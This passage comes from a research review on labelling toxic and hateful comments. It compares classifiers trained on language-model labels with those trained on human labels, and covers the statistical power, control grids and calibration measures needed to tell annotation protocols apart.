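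A machine-labelled test set can also favour the model that labelled it. In *TOXIFRENCH*, a collection of French forum comments (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini labelled about 90% of the comments, all as non-toxic, and a person labelled the rest. GPT-4o-mini then had the highest accuracy of the existing models on the balanced test set, at 87% compared with 84% for the larger GPT-4o. If the researchers drew the non-toxic half of that test set at random, nearly half of all its labels came from GPT-4o-mini. Delaval and colleagues argue that every model did almost perfectly on those easy comments, so the differences come from the ones a person labelled. Separate scores for the human-labelled comments would show whether that is right.

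### Training on machine labels and testing on human ones

If the goal is a classifier that agrees with people, the most useful comparison is between classifiers trained on human labels and classifiers trained on machine labels, both tested on human labels. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) reports that across 14 tasks, classifiers trained on labels from GPT models did slightly worse than those trained on human labels.

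Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found a much larger loss on tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on human labels or on labels from two small Qwen2.5 models, and repeated each training run five times.

| Training labels | Accuracy on human labels | Macro F1 | Standard deviation of accuracy |
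|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 91.1% | 0.752 | 0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 86.9% | 0.652 | 1.7 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 83.9% | 0.565 | 5.3 points |

Macro F1 fell further than accuracy because the language models and the classifiers trained on their labels did worst on the rare categories. The classifier trained on the larger language model's labels did worse than the one trained on the smaller model's.

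Lu and Smith divide a classifier's expected error into two parts: the distance between the human and machine label probabilities, and the error in learning the machine probabilities from limited data. Adding machine labels reduces only the second part, so scores level off early.

Lu and Smith also tried replacing some machine labels with human ones. Replacing the labels the model was least certain about raised macro F1 from 0.565 to only 0.614. Replacing the labels that changed when the prompt contained different examples raised it to 0.741, close to the result with human labels. This suggests that varying the prompt is a better way to find labels that hurt the classifier than using the model's uncertainty. But they do not report how many labels changed with the prompt, so the second method may have used many more human labels.

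Stronger models can do much better. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowdworkers answered two questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile if both answers were yes. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled the same comments using the same two questions, and GPT-5.2 also did so with a prompt that asked for a single verdict. The scores are macro F1 on human majority labels, averaged over four classifier models:

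| Training labels | Share of the same 5,000 comments called hostile | Trained on 3,800 labels | Trained on about 24,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 22.8% | 0.732 | Not available |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 0.706 | 0.745 |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 37.3% | 0.710 | 0.735 |

GPT-5.2's two-question labels were as good for training as the same number of human labels, even though the test labels came from people. One likely reason is that only one person had labelled each training comment, while the test labels combined at least three people's answers. Any two annotators agreed on 80% of the test comments, so the single training labels must have been noisy. The human training labels therefore didn't fully match the test labels, and the language model's consistency may have made up for its different standard.

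Here the prompt's design did affect the classifiers' performance. With 3,800 labels, a prompt that asked two questions instead of one raised macro F1 by 1.8 to 5.0 points, depending on the classifier. Hakimi and colleagues credit the split into two questions, but the prompts differed in other ways too. The single-question prompt counted opposition to immigration policies as hostile, and the two-question prompt asked for a short reason with each answer.

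Part of the gap seems to come from a different threshold for labelling a comment hostile. The one-question labels were more often positive, and classifiers trained on them needed a higher cut-off. The gap nearly vanished with the larger training set, but that set was also less skewed. The researchers had chosen the 5,000 comments in the smaller set to include extra ones labelled hostile under the one-question prompt, which would have exaggerated that prompt's excess of positive labels.

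Classifiers trained on machine labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human training labels, 2% to 14% of errors had confidence above 0.9, compared with 11% to 30% with the larger set of GPT-5.2's two-question labels. A possible explanation is that people disagree about contested comments while a model labels similar ones the same way, so a classifier trained on the model's labels doesn't learn that they are contested. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to moderators would catch a smaller share of errors if its classifier were trained on machine labels.

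Machine labels can conflict with human labels on many texts and still be useful for training a classifier to rank texts by toxicity. Shubeli and colleagues used LLaMA-3's confident labels to adapt BERT to a new dataset. On HateXplain, 35.2% of those labels conflicted with the human ones, and in 99% of the conflicts LLaMA-3 labeled a text hateful when the human annotators had not. The adapted classifiers still reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.85 on human labels. Such one-sided conflicts suggest that much of the disagreement was about the threshold for calling a text hateful.

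Across all six transfers between datasets, training on LLaMA-3's labels alone gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.861, not far below the 0.891 from 2,000 human labels. Using both gave 0.899. Adding LLaMA-3's labels helped much more when there were only 200 human labels, raising the score from 0.765 to 0.865.

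## When is such a test informative?

The absence of a diagonal advantage is evidence of robustness only if the experiment could have detected one. The protocols must disagree on enough texts, the difference must be learnable from the classifier's input, and there must be enough training data to learn it. The test set must also be large enough to distinguish a small advantage from chance.

### Whether there is a difference to learn

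In plain accuracy, the expected diagonal advantage (the gain from training and testing on the same protocol) can't exceed the average difference between the protocols in p, the chance that a text gets a toxic label. If p differs by 20 points on 3% of the texts and not at all on the rest, the advantage is at most 0.6 points. Kern and colleagues' sample was well suited to the test in this respect, because they deliberately chose many tweets on which earlier annotators had disagreed. In a random sample of comments, most would be plainly harmless, so even a large difference between protocols on the others could barely affect the average.

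A classifier that reads only the comment can't learn a difference between protocols that depends on the preceding comment or on the comment's position in the batch. Finding no advantage from training on the test set's protocol is still useful to a developer whose classifier will only ever read single comments, but it doesn't show that annotators made the same judgements under both protocols.

A dataset can look large but contain too few examples to learn from, as with the few dozen toxic examples in Pavlopoulos and colleagues' context experiment. Researchers often check for this with a learning curve. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, found that their models stopped improving well before training on all 2,030 labelled memes. But a flat curve doesn't show that a classifier has learned a rare distinction, because rare texts barely affect the overall score. Plotting the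 diagonal advantage against training set size would be better.

Researchers could test all these conditions at once by introducing a known difference. They could copy one protocol's labels, change the copy by a rule (for example, relabeling every comment with mild swearing as harmless), and run the grid on both sets. If the grid doesn't show an introduced difference of a given size, it could also fail to show a real one of that size.

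### How many test texts are enough?

When two classifiers give the same answer to a text, they are both right or both wrong, so only the texts on which they differ affect the gap in their accuracy. If they differ on a share *q* of *n* texts, each with one label, the standard error of that gap is roughly √(*q*/*n*). If they differ on 5% of 750 texts, for example, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points.

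Suppose that only the matched classifier is right on 3% of the texts and only the other is right on 2%, so the matched one is really one percentage point more accurate. In a test of 750 texts, that means about 22 texts against 15, which could easily happen by chance. The difference would be statistically significant in only about 23% of such tests.

Researchers usually aim for 80%, which they call 80% power. For a true gap δ, the number of texts needed is:

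*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*q* − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. With *q* = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 3,900 texts.

Simulations give similar figures. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) considered two classifiers that differ on 10% of texts, with a true gap of two points. A test of 500 texts had about 25% power to detect the gap, and one of 2,000 had nearly 80%. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) similarly estimates that detecting a one-point improvement takes a few thousand examples.

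Small tests also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. In Card and colleagues' example with 500 texts, the significant gaps were on average 1.9 times the true gap. A significant diagonal advantage from a small test is therefore probably larger than the true advantage.

These figures are for one column of the grid. When both columns are used, a text affects the diagonal advantage only if the two classifiers disagree on it and its two labels differ. It raises the advantage if each label matches the classifier trained on that protocol, and lowers it if each label matches the other classifier. If the labels differ on half of the texts on which the classifiers disagree, the standard error for 750 texts is 0.6 points, and about 1,950 texts are enough to detect a one-point advantage. Each text needs a label under both protocols, so the total is still about 3,900 labels.

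Collecting several labels per text helps less than adding texts. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the texts that matter, three labels on each of 750 texts are about as informative as one label on each of 1,350.

Researchers can compare two finished classifiers more cheaply by running both on a large unlabelled collection and paying for labels only where their answers differ. Among 3,900 texts, they would differ on only about 195. This works for plain accuracy, but not for balanced accuracy or ROC-AUC, which also depend on the labels of the texts where the classifiers agree.

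### Why more seeds are not the answer

Training with more seeds averages out the randomness in training, but every run is still tested on the same texts and labels. Suppose the choice of texts contributes a standard error of 0.8 points to the gap between two classifiers, and training randomness contributes 0.5 points when there is one pair of runs. The total standard error is then about 0.94 points with one pair, 0.82 with ten and 0.80 with a thousand.

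Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources of variation on five tasks, two of which used BERT. Data sampling caused the most variance, and the model's random starting values generally caused less than half as much.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between training runs of a fine-tuned language model was about twice the sampling error from a test of 1,000 items. Researchers therefore need to train with several random seeds, but extra seeds can't replace test texts.

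New splits of the data reduce the error from the choice of test texts. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found that, on medical images and Yelp reviews, averaging over 20 random splits into training and test sets reduced the evaluation error by as much as using a test set up to 11 times larger. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, four splits with 750 different test tweets each would have covered all 3,000 tweets and, by the simple formula, halved the standard error to 0.4 points. Every protocol would have to use the same splits.

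Repeated splits also reveal failed training runs. Eve and colleagues found that BERT had a slightly higher average score on the Yelp reviews than a similar model, XLM-RoBERTa, even though XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on most individual splits. XLM-RoBERTa's average was lower because its training occasionally failed badly. In a grid, one or two such failures could look like a row effect.

Even using many splits doesn't account for the choice of annotators. If two protocols use different people, part of any difference between their labels comes from who happened to be in each group. Suppose four people share the labelling of 3,900 texts, so that each judges about 49 of the 195 texts on which the classifiers differ. If the classifiers differ mainly in strictness, a strict annotator will tend to agree with the same classifier every time. If personal tendencies account for 3% of the variation in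 labels, as in the 2022 experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, the standard error rises from 0.36 to 0.56 points. Doubling the number of texts with the same four people would lower it only to 0.50, so it would be better to recruit more people.

In real toxicity data, accounting for who gave each label can greatly increase the number of labels needed to tell two models apart. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 107,620 social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. They simulated a comparison between a model that matched the annotators and one with 30% of its answers changed at random. When they ignored who had given each label, they needed 500 labels to find a significant difference in accuracy. When they resampled whole batches and the annotators within them, they needed 2,500.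 They tried only a few sample sizes, and none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the fivefold increase is approximate. For some other measures, the number of labels needed only doubled.

The margin of error for a grid should therefore reflect variation in both texts and annotators. Researchers can resample the texts with replacement, do the same with the annotators under each protocol, and then rebuild the labels, retrain the classifiers and recalculate the diagonal advantage. The spread of the results over many repetitions gives the margin of error. All copies of a text have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Resampling only the test data takes much less compute, but it leaves out the uncertainty from training.

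### A control grid

Classifiers can score higher on labels from their own protocol by chance, and a control grid measures how large this diagonal advantage is. Researchers randomly split one protocol's annotators into two halves and treat the halves as two protocols. They train a classifier on each half's labels and test both classifiers on both halves' labels. Both halves have the same question, layout and context, so the protocol can't cause any difference in scores.

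Kern and colleagues' data would allow this, because three people labelled each tweet under each layout. A different person from each batch could go into each half, so that every tweet had one label in each half. For a fair comparison, the grid for two real layouts would also have to use one label per tweet from each layout.

Repeating the random split many times shows how large a diagonal advantage can arise by chance. If there are 750 test tweets, the classifiers differ on 5% of them, and the labels differ on half of those, about 95% of the control grids should have a diagonal advantage between −1.1 and +1.1 points. A one-point advantage between two real layouts would then be within the range expected by chance.

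The average over control grids may not be exactly zero, because the same people label both the training and test texts. If one half of the annotators happens to be stricter, the classifier trained on their labels learns that strictness and does better in the matched cell. This is most likely when there are few annotators. Without a control grid, researchers could mistake this advantage for an effect of the protocol.

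The two halves also provide the baseline for agreement that Kern and colleagues' experiment lacked, both between sets of labels and between classifiers.

Halving the annotators leaves each classifier with fewer labels. Researchers who have randomly assigned people to two protocols can instead pool all the annotators and shuffle them between the protocols, as with groups of different people, which keeps the number of labels the same. Pandita and colleagues build their chance baseline similarly, by randomly mixing the answers of the two models they compare.

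### Cut-offs and contested texts

The test is more informative when researchers calculate every grid twice, once with the classifiers' original cut-offs and once with a cut-off reset for each test protocol. If the diagonal advantage disappears with the reset cut-offs, the protocols probably differ in strictness, or in errors that run mostly in one direction. The new cut-offs have to come from labelled texts outside the test set. Otherwise, researchers would be fitting the classifier to the same labels they use to score it.

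Scores on contested texts can show a difference that is hard to detect in the overall score. Suppose two protocols differ on 2% of texts, such as politely worded prejudice, with p = 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other. The classifiers differ on these texts and, by chance, on another 3% where the protocols agree. With 750 test texts, the overall diagonal advantage is 1.2 points with a standard error of about 0.6, which is borderline. On the 15 texts of polite prejudice, the advantage is 60 points with a standard error of 15, which is much clearer evidence.

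The test is informative only if researchers choose the group of texts without looking at the scores. They might base the choice on the wording of the guidelines, earlier labels or the classifiers' predictions. If they try many groups and report the one with the largest advantage, they will find an advantage even in a control grid.

"Contested" can also mean either that annotators within one protocol split evenly on a text or that two protocols give it different labels. A text with p = 0.5 under both protocols is contested only in the first sense, and it adds noise to the grid but no diagonal advantage.

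A classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to which texts divide annotators. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied cyberbullying comments on Instagram that five people had each rated for severity. About three quarters of the comments were contested, meaning that at most three raters chose the same severity level. Models made 1.9 times as many errors on contested comments as on clear ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because one changed vote can change the majority label that counts as correct. But a model's uncertainty identified contested comments barely better than guessing, with an ROC-AUC of 0.54.

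### More direct measures

A grid is an indirect way to compare protocols. Researchers can also compare the labels themselves, compare the classifiers' predictions, or compare those predictions with the full range of annotators' answers.

For the labels, they should compare how often two annotators disagree across protocols with how often they disagree within one. If p is 0.4 under protocol A and 0.6 under protocol B, two people from the same protocol disagree 48% of the time and two people from different protocols 52%. The excess of four percentage points is the squared difference in p, 0.2². In general:

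disagreement across protocols − average disagreement within them = average of (p_A − p_B)²

This needs at least two labels per text under each protocol but no classifier. It separates the effect of the protocol from ordinary disagreement among annotators, which comparing majority labels does not.

Agreement between two models' predictions shows how many comments they would treat differently. Two of Bisharat and colleagues' models had macro F1 scores of 0.693 and 0.682 after adjustment, yet they gave different severity labels to 19% of the comments. They disagreed about whether a comment was severe, which would send it to a moderator urgently, in only 2% of cases. A platform might therefore consider the two models interchangeable for urgent cases but not for grading milder abuse.

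The same study shows how much a score on majority labels can leave out. Using 9,553 comments with three levels of severity, the researchers trained one model on each comment's majority label and an otherwise identical model on the proportion of annotators who chose each level. They scored both models with macro F1, which measured agreement with the majority label, and with the Brier score, which measured the squared distance between the predicted and actual proportions, so lower is better.

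| Model | Macro F1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.685 | 0.294 |
| Trained on majority labels, then adjusted | 0.682 | 0.144 |
| Trained on proportions | 0.696 | 0.155 |
| Trained on proportions, then adjusted | 0.693 | 0.137 |

The four versions have nearly the same macro F1, but the Brier score of the first is about twice that of the others. The main problem was overconfidence. The adjustment applies a formula with 12 fitted numbers to the model's output probabilities and needs no retraining. It worked almost as well when the researchers fitted it to one label per comment instead of five. A perfect Brier score was impossible because five annotators are a small sample of the people who might have judged a comment. Bisharat and colleagues estimate the best possible score at 0.069.

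The Brier score is also useful inside a train-test grid. If p is 0.1 under one protocol and 0.4 under the other, both classifiers call the text harmless, and plain accuracy shows no diagonal advantage. The Brier score does show one, because it penalizes a classifier for predicting 10% when 40% of annotators find the text toxic. For yes-or-no labels and ample data, the diagonal advantage in squared error is again the average of (p_A − p_B)². Researchers can therefore compare it with the excess disagreement between the labels, after making the same adjustment for the classifiers' overconfidence. If the excess disagreement is 0.004 and the diagonal advantage is 0.001, the classifiers have picked up only about a quarter of the difference.

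A model can fit the combined answers well and still fit some people's answers better than others'. On a separate dataset about irony, Bisharat and colleagues scored models against men's and women's answers. Women's answers were harder to predict, and training on proportions improved the fit to both groups without changing the gap between them. The researchers note that sparser or more varied labels may explain part of this gap.

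Each measure suits a different decision:

| Measure | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the protocols' labels | Whether to merge two sets of labels, or to estimate how common toxicity is from only one protocol |
| Agreement between the classifiers' predictions | Whether switching protocols would change which comments a platform hides |
| Fit to the distribution of annotators' answers | Whether to show moderators a score as an estimate of how divided people are |
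| Train-test grid | Which labels to buy for training when the target standard is known, and whether labels from another protocol will do |

### Robust labels can still be wrong

A cross-protocol test cannot show that the labels are right, because both protocols may share an error. For example, if neither protocol shows annotators the preceding comment, annotators under both will probably label a sarcastic "Great argument!" harmless. Both classifiers will then learn to label such comments harmless, and those predictions will be scored as correct on both test sets. Transfer between the protocols would look excellent however many sarcastic insults the classifiers missed.

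Language models can also introduce a shared error. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared labels from people who worked alone with labels from people who had seen a language model's suggestions. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 on the first set. Treating the labels made with suggestions as correct significantly inflated the models' measured performance. If two protocols both offered suggestions from the same model, their labels could agree well because the suggestions had influenced both sets.

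More data from the same two protocols will not reveal an error they share. As Eve and colleagues point out, when labels are systematically wrong, a score measures agreement with whoever produced them. To find a shared error, researchers need evidence from outside both protocols, such as judgements from people who have read the whole conversation.

Nor does a diagonal advantage show that either protocol is wrong, since the two may simply ask different questions.

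### Has anyone run a full grid with current language models?

No published study appears to have trained current language models on labels from several protocols for the same texts and reported results for every pairing of training and test protocols. Binns and colleagues used a simple word-counting classifier, and Kern and colleagues used BERT and LSTMs. Later studies with larger models tested only some of the pairings or changed the texts along with the labels.

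The closest study is by Herrmann and colleagues, who took 2,030 memes already labeled for hatefulness and added labels for incivility (a rude tone) and intolerance (attacks on groups or on pluralism). They fine-tuned two models that read both images and text, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, and tested each one on the kind of labels it was trained on and on the other kind. The two sets of labels differ in the question asked, the guidelines and the annotators, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one feature of the protocol.

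Models trained on the new labels missed fewer harmful memes. When LLaVA-1.6 was trained on hatefulness labels, the share of harmful memes it missed was 74 percentage points higher than the share of harmless memes it wrongly flagged. Training on the new labels reduced that gap to 42 points. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gap fell from 54 points to 28. A lower threshold for flagging could produce the same pattern, so these results don't show that the models learned a different meaning.

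Both models have about seven billion parameters and are well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might learn a subtle difference between protocols from a few hundred examples, which would produce a diagonal advantage where BERT shows none. Or it might rely more on what it already associates with hate speech and be less affected by the labels. We can't tell from the existing grids which is more likely.

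The results for BERT still matter in practice because developers continue to use similar models. Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT as their classifier in November 2026 because a large language model costs substantially more to run on each comment.
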